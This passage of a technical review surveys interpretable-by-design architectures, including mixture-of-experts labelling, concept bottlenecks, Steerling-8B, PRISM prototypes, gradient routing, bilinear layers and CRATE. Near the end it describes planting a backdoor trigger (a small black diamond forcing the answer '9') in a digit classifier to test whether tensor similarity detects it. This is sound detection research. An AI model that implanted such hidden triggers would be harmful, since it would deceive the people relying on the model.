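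However, each model's result is the best from any layer and any expert. That best was picked from 32 results for OLMo-7B, 256 for Mixtral, 1,024 for OLMoE and 6,144 for Qwen3-30B. The best of 6,144 will tend to look better than the best of 32 even if the neurons are no clearer on average.

They also tested an expert's neurons only on tokens that the router had sent to that expert. A neuron in a dense model had to pick out denominators from the whole sample, but for a neuron in an expert, the router had already filtered the sample. If 90% of the tokens an expert receives are denominators, a classifier that labels everything a denominator has an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on a balanced sample. Balancing the sample before routing, as the researchers did, doesn't prevent this. The results are good evidence that a router and a neuron together can detect a concept, but weaker evidence that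 the neuron is monosemantic. A fairer test would include every token, count a neuron's activation as zero when its expert doesn't run, and give each model the same number of attempts.

### One label per expert

Herbst and colleagues also tried to describe whole experts. They ran two million tokens through the models in 32-token snippets and measured how much each expert added to the residual stream at each token by the size of gᵢEᵢ(x). For each expert, they took the 40 snippets with the highest peaks. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a label from 20 of these, then used the label to distinguish ten of the remaining 20 from ten snippets that belonged to other experts. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and another works mostly on patents and legal documents.

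The labels also predicted the experts' behaviour on new text. Gemini wrote sentences to match the labels of 30 OLMoE experts, and in most cases the matching expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router did not select a given expert 80% of the time.

But an OLMoE expert runs on one token in eight, or about 250,000 of the two million. A label based on 40 peaks could miss most of what the expert does, just as a label based on a neuron's strongest activations can miss its weaker ones. Even the peaks can be mixed. One expert was labeled "second half of common abbreviations" because 11 of its 20 snippets contained "i.e.". The rest included "An" before "swers", "N" before "issen", and the drive letters in file paths. The expert's single function may be to complete words and other strings from their first letters, but that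 is hardly a single concept.

Other labels suggest that experts cover whole families of concepts. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) labels each of the 128 experts in one layer. Its labels include "Java and Android programming", which is broad, and "graph algorithms and blockchain protocols", which combines two subjects. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts in late layers have narrow tasks rather than broad domains. They find that an expert's outputs differ more from the layer's average when they sort the vocabulary into 5,000 groups instead of ten. But this is weak evidence, because using finer groups almost always increases such a difference.

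### Paths through several experts

Ye and colleagues studied six open mixture-of-experts models with 7 to 106 billion parameters and reached a different conclusion. They consider single experts polysemantic, largely on the basis of earlier studies, and look instead at the path a token takes through the experts in successive layers. In Qwen3-30B, a colon takes different paths depending on whether it marks a type in Python, introduces what follows, or separates hours from minutes.

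They also grouped about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens by the top-scoring expert in each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Tokens with the same top expert in all nine layers often had related meanings. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, and another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat.

Narrow groups are easier to describe than broad ones, though, and these are extremely narrow. With 32 experts per layer, there are 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, possible paths through nine layers. To find out what routing contributes, the researchers split the residual stream into the part the router can read and the part it can't, then grouped tokens by each part separately across the same nine layers. At least 95% of the groups were interpretable either way. But ten tokens from a group based on the readable part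 included 4.3 different tokens on average, compared with 1.1 for the other part, where groups mostly repeated one token. The router thus seems to respond more to a token's function than to its form, but grouping by the part it can't read also produces legible groups.

The two studies may be compatible, because Herbst and colleagues labelled an expert's largest contributions, while Ye and colleagues counted every token for which an expert ranked first. An expert could have one prominent use and many minor ones. If concepts correspond to paths, however, nobody could remove a concept on its own by deleting one expert, because that expert belongs to many other paths too.

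### Monet and its 262,144 experts

Some designers have changed the mixture itself to make it more legible. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) introduces a model of the same name with 262,144 experts per layer. Storing that many separate MLPs would take too much memory, so the researchers factorise the experts, building each from two shared parts. With 512 versions of each part, a layer stores only 1,024 parts but can form 512 × 512 = 262,144 pairs. The number of parameters therefore grows with the square root of the number of experts. In an example in Monet's code, between 11 and 102 experts are active on each token of "City and County of San Francisco".

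Sharing limits how far the experts can specialise. Each part belongs to 512 experts, so training can't change one expert without changing others.

Park and colleagues report that switching off the experts associated with a subject, a language or toxic text removed the corresponding knowledge without harming general performance. This is stronger evidence than a label, because it shows what the model loses without those experts. But they switched off experts in sets, so the result doesn't show that each expert holds one concept. If a thousand experts each mixed genetics, anatomy and botany, switching them all off would still remove biology and leave other subjects intact. Showing that each holds one concept would require switching them off one at a time and checking which narrow abilities disappear.

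### MoE-X as one wide layer

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, start from the observation that wide networks with few active neurons tend to be more readable, but are expensive to train directly. Their model, MoE-X, uses a mixture to get the width cheaply. This works because a mixture is equivalent to one wide MLP. With two experts,

g₁V₁ReLU(U₁x) + g₂V₂ReLU(U₂x) = [V₁ V₂] · [g₁ReLU(U₁x); g₂ReLU(U₂x)]

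The right-hand side places the neurons of both experts side by side in one hidden layer. If the second expert doesn't run, g₂ is zero and so are all of that expert's neurons. Korznikov and colleagues make a similar point when they suggest that larger sparse models could be practical, since mixtures routinely make MLP layers 8 to 64 times wider without a proportional rise in computation.

MoE-X also encourages sparsity within experts, because routing alone doesn't limit how many neurons are active in a selected expert. It uses ReLU, which sets many activations to exactly zero, and its router favours experts that would have few active neurons on the token. If a token would activate 300 neurons in one expert and 20 in another, the router tends to favour the second. However, an expert may have few active neurons because it is irrelevant to the token, so sparsity alone can't identify the right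 expert. The prediction loss has to counteract the router's tendency to choose irrelevant experts in such cases.

Yang and colleagues tested MoE-X on chess, where researchers can compare a neuron's activity with known facts such as which piece is on a square, and on ordinary text. MoE-X performed about as well as dense models. On text, they report a better perplexity than GPT-2 (perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) and higher interpretability than methods based on SAEs. Neither is a demanding standard, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and SAEs with nearly random directions can also score well. The result is also weak evidence about ordinary mixtures, because they lack the sparsity that MoE-X adds inside its experts.

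### More experts, or smaller ones?

Models with more experts seem to divide their work more clearly. *OLMoE* (2024) compares how the OLMoE model and Mixtral route text from different sources, such as scientific papers and code. Mixtral uses its eight experts almost equally for every source, while many of OLMoE's 64 experts handle much more of some sources than others. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) provides causal evidence from image classifiers with factorised experts. The researchers removed one expert at a time and measured how much accuracy fell for each image class. The more experts a model had, the fewer classes depended on each one.

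The effect of the number of experts is hard to separate from the effect of their size. Mixtral's experts have 14 times as many neurons as OLMoE's, and in the toy mixtures of Chaudhari and colleagues, experts shrank from five dimensions to one as their number grew from 4 to 20. A smaller expert has less room for unrelated features, but it may also depend more on other experts to represent a concept. The large models also differ in the share of experts that run and in their training data. To find out which of these factors matters, researchers would have to train models on the same text and change one factor at a time.

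Direct evidence that routing reduces superposition comes only from toy networks, where the experimenters know every feature. In large models, researchers have measured labels, probes and routing patterns, which could all look clear even if individual neurons inside each expert still respond to several concepts.

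## Can designers fix in advance where each concept is stored?

In a mixture-of-experts model, training determines what each expert stores, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. A designer can instead assign a concept to each unit before training, then train the unit to represent it.

### Predicting through named concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, took this approach with image classifiers. Their model for knee X-rays first estimates concepts that doctors use, such as bone spurs, and then predicts the severity of arthritis from those estimates alone. The layer of concept units is a bottleneck because the prediction has no other input. In the simplest version,

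score = b + Σ wₖcₖ

where cₖ is the activation of concept k, wₖ is its weight and b is a constant. Suppose a model judges film reviews with three concepts and b is zero:

| Concept | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the acting | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Dull plot | 0.5 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Jokes that work | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

The score is 0.7, which corresponds to a 67% probability that the review is positive. Switching off "dull plot" raises the score by exactly 1.5, to 2.2, and the probability to 90%. This effect is easy to calculate because only a weighted sum lies between the concept and the score, whereas the output of a neuron deep inside a dense model passes through many further layers.

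People can also correct a concept's value. If the model misses a bone spur, a doctor can change the activation for bone spurs and get a new prediction. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections made their models considerably more accurate.

### What else a named unit can carry

Designers tie a unit to a concept by adding a penalty to the training loss when the unit's output doesn't match the concept's labels. But the output can match the labels and still carry other information, which researchers call leakage.

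Suppose the film model has one unit for praise of the acting and another for praise of the directing, with weights of 50 and −50. On one review their activations are 0.82 and 0.80. Both correctly indicate praise, but the difference of 0.02 adds 1.0 to the score. If training has made that difference depend on whether the review mentions an award, then awards affect the score even though no unit is named for them. The prediction loss encourages this whenever the listed concepts leave out something useful.

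Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that concept units do encode information beyond their concepts, and that the natural remedies do not fully work. Researchers can look for leakage in several ways:

- They can replace the activations with correct human labels. If the predictions get worse, the last layer was probably relying on something the labels don't contain.
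- They can train the same model with concepts that are irrelevant to the task. If it still predicts well, the names explain little of its success.
- They can train a separate classifier to detect an unlisted attribute, such as awards, from the activations. It should do no better than a classifier that sees only the human labels.

One remedy is to round every activation to 0 or 1, which removes the difference of 0.02. But units can still carry information through patterns in their mistakes, and 20 rounded units have about a million possible combinations of values. Another remedy is to train the last layer on human labels instead of the units' activations, so it never learns to use small differences in those activations.

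If the concept list is incomplete, both remedies make the model lose information it needs. This would severely limit a language model, which has to predict any word in its vocabulary. Designers of language models have therefore relaxed the bottleneck, either by letting training determine what the units mean or by adding a path around them.

### A fixed set of meanings for each word

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, give every word in the vocabulary 16 sense vectors, which stay the same in every context. At each position, the model adds up the sense vectors of the words so far:

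o = Σⱼ Σₗ αⱼₗ sₗ(xⱼ)

Here sₗ(xⱼ) is sense l of the j-th word, and αⱼₗ is a weight of zero or more that depends on the context. The scores for the next word are a linear function of o, so each sense raises or lowers the score of every word by a fixed amount multiplied by αⱼₗ. A person can interpret a sense by listing the words whose scores it raises most.

For example, suppose one sense of "nurse" raises the score of "she" by 2 more than that of "he" and has a weight of 0.5. Removing it reduces the gap between the scores by 1, so the odds of "she" against "he" fall by a factor of about 2.7. Hewitt and colleagues traced part of their model's gender bias to one sense and reduced the bias by lowering that sense's weight for all words. Their model had 170 million parameters and matched the loss of an ordinary transformer with 124 million.

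No part of the prediction bypasses the senses. But an ordinary transformer computes the weights α, so a person can see which senses contributed to a prediction but not why they received their weights. The senses also acquire their meanings during training, so the designer knows where the senses of "nurse" are stored but not which one will relate to gender.

### Attaching labelled concepts to a language model

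In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) assign meanings to a model's concept units in advance. For text classification, a language model proposes concepts for each class, and a second model scores how well each concept matches each text. The concept units learn to reproduce these scores, and a linear layer predicts the class from them. The resulting classifiers are about as accurate as ordinary ones.

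Automatic labelling makes long concept lists practical, but it can also leak a text's class into its concept labels. The researchers correct the scores by setting a concept to zero whenever it belongs to a different class from the text. If "dull plot" belongs to the negative class, its label is zero for every positive review, including one that complains of a dull plot. The unit may therefore learn to detect a negative verdict as well as a dull plot. Checking the unit against human labels could reveal this problem, which checking it against the corrected labels would not.

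Generating text requires much more information than a short list of concepts provides, so Sun and colleagues add an ordinary layer beside the concept units. To keep the named concepts out of that layer, they train a classifier to find them there, while training the layer to make the classifier fail. This directly discourages the model from bypassing the concept units, although another classifier might still find the concepts in the ordinary layer. The training also does not stop the named units from carrying extra information.

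### Known and discovered concepts in Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs has applied the idea to a model with 8 billion parameters and 1.35 trillion tokens of training text. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to human concepts and to its training data. The model is a diffusion model, meaning that it generates text by filling in masked tokens. Before the output, it splits its internal vector into three parts:

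h = known concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

The model has about 33,000 known concepts, whose units learn from labels, and about 100,000 discovered concepts, whose meanings come from training. The first two parts of h are each a sum of concept vectors multiplied by their activations. The output scores are a linear function of h, so anyone can calculate how much each concept added to each word's score and remove that contribution without retraining.

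Guide Labs names the discovered concepts after training. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes how the company projects each one into the vocabulary to see which words it makes more likely. This shows how the unit affects the next word, but not what activates the unit. The same post argues that untangling a finished model is irreducibly ambiguous without strong assumptions. Naming the discovered concepts involves a similar ambiguity, and they make up three quarters of Steerling's concept units.

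Guide Labs reports that, on text held out from training, over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from concepts. Up to 16% therefore comes from outside them, although the company's *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* claims that the design "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The 84% also combines known concepts, which people named in advance, with discovered ones. If the discovered concepts supplied 60 percentage points, for example, the known ones would supply only 24.

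A small remainder can also change a prediction. If the concepts give "Paris" a score of 10.0 and "Rome" 9.8, a remainder that adds 0.5 to "Rome" changes the answer. Removing the remainder is therefore a more useful check. Guide Labs did this on several benchmarks and reports only a small effect, which is good evidence that the concept units can do those tasks without it. The result is weaker evidence about open-ended text, where the model has to choose among far more words, and it can't rule out leakage within the units.

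Guide Labs also reports that the model detects known concepts with an AUC of 96.2%. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than one without it. Under standard assumptions, a detector with this AUC could find 89% of the texts with a concept while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. For a concept that occurs in one text in 1,000, that would mean more than 100 false alarms for every correct detection. A high AUC therefore does not guarantee that a rare concept is present when its unit is active. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more texts that contain the concept.

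Removing an active concept from *Steerling-8B* generally changes the output, because the output is a sum. A forum post about the model therefore overstates the problem when it objects that training activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The more serious worry is that a unit affects the output for reasons its label doesn't cover.

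Guide Labs reports that Steerling beats LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B on an average of seven benchmarks, with less training computation. It also says Steerling performs within range of models trained with two to ten times as much computation. LLaMA 2 dates from 2023, so it is an undemanding baseline. Comparisons with other developers' models also can't isolate how much the concept units reduce performance, because the training data and methods differ too.

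### Tracing predictions to prototypes

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make that comparison more directly in *Prototype Language Models*. Three of the four researchers list Guide Labs affiliations. Their design, PRISM, explains each prediction through prototypes, learned vectors that each stand for a cluster of similar positions in the training text. They report that, across models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters, PRISM's average benchmark accuracy is at most 2.5 percentage points below that of matched dense models, and in some cases higher.

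PRISM compares the transformer's final vector z with every prototype pᵢ and keeps the k most similar ones. Each has an activation aᵢ equal to its cosine similarity with z, or zero if that is negative. Then

r = z − Σ aᵢpᵢ

scores = Σ aᵢWpᵢ + Wr

where W turns a vector into a score for each word and r is the remainder. One term in the training loss makes the remainder small. Two others pull each prototype towards its nearest token vector and each token vector towards its nearest prototype.

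In one example, a story about Timmy says that something broken "can be fixed with a little". One active prototype supports "bit", as in "a little bit", another supports practical words such as "help" and "work", and a third supports "love", "effort" and "creativity". The researchers can also look up training passages near each prototype. As with Steerling's discovered concepts, the prototypes are named afterwards, here by Claude Sonnet 4.

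Substituting the first equation into the second gives scores = Wz, the same scores an ordinary output layer would compute from that vector. The prototypes therefore don't restrict the prediction as a true bottleneck would. Any set of vectors would satisfy the two equations with a suitable remainder, so the explanation is useful only if the remainder matters little and the prototypes are meaningful.

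Ley and colleagues tested the remainder in a 124-million-parameter model trained on the TinyStories collection. With 1,024 prototypes and 16 active at a time, the loss was 1.251. Removing the prototypes raised it by 8.076, while removing the remainder raised it by 0.636. The prediction therefore depends mostly on the prototypes, but removing the remainder still lowers the typical probability of the correct token from about 29% to 15%.

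The importance of the remainder depends on how many prototypes can be active:

| Active prototypes | Loss | Rise in loss without the remainder | Weighted rank of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.253 | 0.951 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 1.251 | 0.636 | 15.4 |
| 32 | 1.250 | 0.364 | 44.3 |
| 64 | 1.246 | 0.196 | 43.1 |

The last column gives the correct token's rank among the words that the active prototypes favour, weighted by each prototype's contribution. A low number means the prototypes are specific to the prediction. Allowing fewer prototypes makes them more specific but leaves more of the prediction to the remainder, while the normal loss hardly changes. Neither the loss nor the specificity alone shows this tradeoff.

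The size of the remainder is also a poor guide to what the prototypes mean. When the researchers trained without the two clustering terms, removing the remainder raised the loss by about as much as before, 0.610. But the prototypes' average similarity to their nearest token vectors fell from 0.987 to 0.179. In one example, the prototype that contributed most to "cake" favoured words such as "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without clustering, and "cake", "pastry" and "dessert" with it. Steerling's figure of 84% has the same limitation, since concepts could account for most of a prediction and still be poorly named.

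Some prototypes remain broad even with clustering. If each token had 16 active prototypes chosen at random from 1,024, about 78% of token pairs would share none. Ley and colleagues found that only 26.8% of pairs shared none. Some prototypes must therefore be active on a large share of tokens, and a narrow label is unlikely to describe them well.

The researchers also added prototypes to a finished dense model. After further training, the best version reached an average similarity of only 0.473 between prototypes and their nearest token vectors. Its loss was about the same as that of the model that had prototypes from the start. This supports including prototypes early, even though training still determines what each one represents.

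PRISM can also estimate which training examples influenced a prediction, and it does this about 500 times faster than methods that work on a finished dense model with the same memory use. The training passages near a prototype help a person interpret it, but similarity alone doesn't show that they caused a prediction. Researchers could test that by retraining the model without those passages. Steerling's tracing is coarser in the company's demonstration, which shows how the concepts in a piece of output are distributed across sources such as Wikipedia and ArXiv.

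### Choosing which parameters learn

PRISM and Steerling make the last step before the output readable, but ordinary layers still determine which concepts become active. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) uses masks to control which parameters learn from which data, so designers can assign a concept to a location deeper in the network.

The model processes each text as usual and computes its loss. During the update, a mask blocks some of the gradients. In the simplest form,

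new weight = old weight − η · m · gradient

where η is the step size and the mask m is 1 if the weight may learn from this text and 0 if it may not. Suppose a designer reserves weight A for medical text and excludes weight B. On a medical text, their gradients are 0.4 and 0.3. With a step size of 0.1, A falls by 0.04 and B stays the same. Over many such texts, the knowledge they teach should settle in the reserved region.

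Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the list and 5 to 9 to the other. When they trained a new decoder on the half reserved for 5 to 9, it reconstructed those digits well but 0 to 4 poorly. The new decoder could have learned to use any trace of 0 to 4 in that half, so its failure is better evidence of separation than a failure of the original decoder would be.

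Researchers reserved one coordinate of a language model's residual stream for learning from the word "California". The coordinate also became associated with related words that they had not routed to it, including other place names. In another experiment, they routed learning from stories about forests to extra neurons. Removing those neurons harmed predictions on forest stories much more than on other stories.

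The spread to related words means designers don't have to label every relevant example. It probably happens because, once the reserved region helps with a subject, the model also uses it on similar unlabelled text, which trains the region further. But the spread also makes the boundary hard to control, so a designer who wants only California may get other states too. The masks don't restrict what the model computes when it processes text, so the rest of the network can still learn about California from text that the designer did not route. Knowing that a region holds virology, for example, also doesn't make its neurons readable, because they may mix many virology concepts, as the neurons inside a specialised expert can.

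### Who chooses the concepts?

Koh and colleagues could use concepts that doctors had already defined for a narrow task, but general language models have no such list. Sun and colleagues let a language model propose the concepts, and Guide Labs supplied about 33,000 of its own. Whoever writes the list also decides how finely to divide a subject and where each concept ends. For example, two people may disagree about whether a joke is toxic, but a unit called "toxic" reflects whichever judgement produced its labels.

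A list of concepts can also omit something important. If the film model's list has no concept for sarcasm, the model may treat a sarcastic "what a masterpiece" as praise. Or it may learn to recognise sarcasm anyway and lower the activation of "praise for the acting" whenever the reviewer is joking. That improves its predictions but makes its explanation less accurate, because the unit now also depends on sarcasm, which its name doesn't mention.

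Discovered concepts and prototypes let the model represent what the list leaves out, but a person has to interpret them after training, which naming the units first was meant to avoid. Designers could test this arrangement by leaving out a concept for which they have labels, such as sarcasm, and retraining the model. They could then check whether sarcasm appears in a discovered unit that a person can recognise, spreads through the remainder, or changes the activations of units named for other concepts.

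## Can layers be built so that their function is read from the weights?

Gradient routing and Steerling both leave much of the computation to ordinary MLP layers. Researchers generally have to run such a layer on text and study its activations to find out what it does. Some designers have changed the mathematical form of the layers so that a person can work out what a layer does from its weights.

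The nonlinearity in an ordinary MLP makes the layer's function hard to read from its weights. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The weight on x₁ is 1, but raising x₁ from 0 to 1 increases the activation by 1 if x₂ is 1, by 0.5 if x₂ is 0.5, and not at all if x₂ is 0. Once we know which neurons are on, the layer is a matrix, but ten neurons have up to 1,024 combinations of on and off, each with its own matrix. *TensorLens* (2026) shows how to write an entire ordinary transformer as one linear operator, but that operator depends on the input, so every text has a different one.

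### Multiplication in place of a threshold

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied a layer that multiplies two weighted sums instead of applying a threshold to one:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Here W and V both hold input weights, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and a third matrix turns the neurons' activations into the layer's output. Many current language models use a similar layer, with a smooth nonlinearity on one side of the product. In small models, removing that nonlinearity made little difference to the loss.

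If a neuron has input weights w and v, its activation is

(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x

The matrix wvᵀ has one entry for every pair of inputs, which says how much their product contributes. Any output of the layer is a weighted sum of neurons, so it also has the form xᵀBx, where B is the same weighted sum of the neurons' matrices. Since x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁, we can average B with its transpose without changing the output. The resulting symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors eᵢ, directions that B only stretches or flips, each by a factor λᵢ called its eigenvalue. The output is therefore

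xᵀBx = Σ λᵢ(eᵢ·x)²

Take a neuron with w = (2, 0) and v = (0, 1), where x₁ stands for negation and x₂ for negative sentiment, with positive sentiment counting as −1. The neuron computes 2x₁x₂, and the symmetric matrix is

B = [0 1; 1 0]

Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −1. This gives

xᵀBx = ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½(x₁ − x₂)²

| Input | x₁, x₂ | First term | Second term | Output |
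|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation alone | 1, 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Negative sentiment alone | 0, 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Negation and negative sentiment | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Negation and positive sentiment | 1, −1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The two terms cancel unless both inputs are present, so the layer works as an AND gate.

Pearce and colleagues found a circuit much like this in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. They used SAEs to find features in the input and output of an MLP layer. One output unit is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes words such as "good" and "safe" more likely. Its matrix has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. Inputs for negation and negative sentiment interact strongly with each other, but each hardly interacts with itself. These two eigenvectors predict the unit's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or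 0.76 when the unit is active. The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit.

They also tested larger models, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. For most SAE units, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 (just over half of the variance) on tokens where the unit was active. Correlations on other tokens were lower. The result depended on how long they trained the SAE. In one layer, 16 times as much training raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while standard measures of the SAE's quality barely changed. This is partly encouraging, because the SAE learns only from activations and still came to agree better with structure in the weights. But it also means that nobody can yet read these layers from their weights alone, because the weights show how one SAE unit depends on others, but the units themselves come from the SAE.

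### Eigenvectors that people recognise

Image classifiers don't need an SAE, because their outputs are already labelled. Pearce and colleagues trained networks with one bilinear layer to recognise handwritten digits, calculated the eigenvectors for each digit and drew them as images. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors detect its top stroke in different positions, and the next two detect the bottom curve. The negative eigenvectors, which count against a 5, are harder to interpret. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points. The most important eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

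The weights also revealed a fault in the network when it was trained without added noise: the eigenvectors were concentrated on stray pixels at the edge of the image. The researchers used these eigenvectors to build a pattern that made the network mistake other digits for a chosen one, without running the network to find it. The pattern used only pixels that are active in less than 1% of images. This is good evidence that the eigenvectors show what the network responds to. However, the form of the layer did not guarantee recognisable strokes, which became clear only with the right training.

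An eigenvector responds equally to a pattern and to its opposite because each term is a square, and this limits what it can show. In the example above, the input (−1, −1) also gives 2. Sometimes this is the correct behavior. One classifier had to accept images that resembled either a particular "1" or its photographic negative, and a single eigenvector computed this. In other cases, the two halves of an eigenvector may be unrelated.

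Eigenvectors must also be perpendicular, whereas features in superposition overlap. Suppose an output responds to two concepts with directions a and b, each of length 1 and 60 degrees apart, so that B = aaᵀ + bbᵀ. The eigenvectors point along a + b and a − b, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. Both eigenvectors mix the two concepts, although the output depends on each separately. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that eigenvectors may not be monosemantic, and suggest breaking the weights into sparse, overlapping directions instead.

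### From one layer to a whole model

The equation xᵀBx describes one layer. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025), Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues stacked three bilinear layers to recognise house numbers in photographs. They ranked the dimensions between layers by importance to the whole network and could remove about 70% of them without lowering accuracy. When they traced the last layer's main eigenvectors back to the pixels, they saw recognisable digits.

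The tracing worked because the first two layers were almost linear. A constant input of 1 lets a bilinear layer compute linear functions, and about 90% of the weight in those two layers was on products with this constant. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to be harder to read. In their own comparison, bilinear networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones, although they claim the accuracy is the same.

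A transformer also has attention, which normally uses a softmax, but researchers can replace the softmax with the product of two simpler attention patterns. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (Riggs, 2026) reports that 500-million-parameter models with both changes needed only about 4% more data to reach the same loss, though they had more attention weights. Riggs had not yet interpreted those models.

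The whole transformer is then close to a polynomial, apart from details such as normalisation, but the polynomial isn't necessarily short. A bilinear MLP has degree 2 and this kind of attention has degree 5, so one attention layer followed by one MLP can produce terms of degree 10, and two of these blocks can produce terms of degree 100. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, presents description rather than efficiency as the benefit of this mathematics for interpretability, but a complete description is of little use to a person if it has too many terms to read.

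It can still be useful for calculation. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure whether two models compute the same function. Comparing weights directly is unreliable, because doubling W and halving V changes every weight but none of the outputs. Comparing outputs on test data misses differences that appear only on other inputs. The paper's measure, tensor similarity, uses the weights to calculate how closely two models would agree on average over random inputs. It equals 1 only if one model's function is a positive multiple of the other's.

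They tested it by training a backdoor into a digit classifier: it had to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean images gave no sign of it. The researchers then checked how clearly each measure separated versions of the model from before and after the change:

| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
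| Direct comparison of weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last measure did best, but it requires knowing the trigger in advance. Tensor similarity identified the affected digit without any images, but it did not reveal the diamond and needed an earlier version of the model for comparison. Because random inputs differ from real ones, it may also register differences that no real input would produce. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also followed a two-layer language model through training and saw distinct stages, but they say their evidence that the method detects changes is stronger than their evidence that it identifies the components responsible. Bilinear layers thus allow exact algebraic analysis of their operation, but a person still has to find directions that mean something.

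### Layers derived from an objective

In *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), Yu and colleagues start from a different question, namely what each layer is for. They write down a mathematical objective for a good representation and derive a transformer, called CRATE, whose layers are steps towards it. Let Z hold the vectors of all the tokens. The objective, which the layers should increase, is

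R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

The first term, R, is the coding rate, roughly the number of bits per token needed to store the vectors within a permitted error. Along one direction, the rate is ½ log₂(1 + a), where a measures how large the tokens' values are relative to that error. A direction takes 2 bits when a is 15 and 1 bit when a is 3. The second term, Rᶜ, adds up the coding rates of the tokens' projections onto several learned subspaces, which have far fewer dimensions than the full space. The last term is the L0 of the vectors, multiplied by a constant λ. The objective therefore favours tokens that differ from one another overall, are compact within each subspace and have few nonzero entries.

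Each layer takes two steps:

1. The compression step lowers Rᶜ. It compares the tokens' projections onto each subspace and moves each token towards those with similar projections. This turns out to be close to an attention head that uses one matrix for its queries, keys and values, where an ordinary head has separate matrices.
2. The sparsifying step replaces the MLP. It rewrites each token vector z as a sparse combination of the columns of a learned dictionary D.

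The second step is one round of a standard method for finding sparse codes:

z_new = ReLU(z + ηDᵀ(z − Dz) − ηλ)

where η is the step size. The middle term corrects the error that would result from using z itself as the code, and the last term pushes small entries to zero. If D were the identity matrix and ηλ were 0.1, the entries 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05 would become 0.8, 0.2 and 0. ReLU acts here on the token vector itself, so CRATE's residual stream has a privileged basis.

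Yu and colleagues report strong results on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, though they did not try to match the best models. They argue that each layer is interpretable because it comes from a well-understood objective. A longer version of *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) adds that CRATE's internal representations have clearer meanings than those of ordinary transformers.

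But training adjusts the subspaces and dictionaries to improve the predictions, not to optimise this objective. Each layer also has its own subspaces and dictionary, so successive layers aren't steps towards one fixed goal. The derivation also relies on approximations, such as taking one round of a method that normally needs many. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether a trained layer still does what its designers intended. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook that covers CRATE, reports that the measures of compression and sparsity fall consistently from layer to layer.

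This supports the derivation, but those two measures would also be low if every token ended up with the same sparse vector, which would destroy the information that R is meant to preserve. All three terms therefore have to move in the right direction. Even then, the objective would explain why a layer compresses its tokens, but not what any subspace represents. One subspace might represent animals and another a mixture of textures and backgrounds, and both could satisfy the objective equally well.

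### Transformers that convert to code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) go furthest in making the computation explicit. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, they train a transformer under constraints that let them convert it into a Python program with exactly the same behaviour.

The residual stream in these models is a list of separate variables, each with a fixed number of possible values. An attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, and writes its result to a new variable. Since no two variables share space, the variables can't be in superposition. Every head has a table that gives one matching key for each possible query. The head attends only to the nearest token with that key, or to the start of the text if there is none. Some heads count matches instead. The MLPs are lookup tables, so one that reads two variables with eight values each has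 64 rows.

Gradient descent can't directly learn choices such as which variable to read. Friedman and colleagues therefore train probabilities over the options, make the choices increasingly definite during training, and keep the most likely option at the end.

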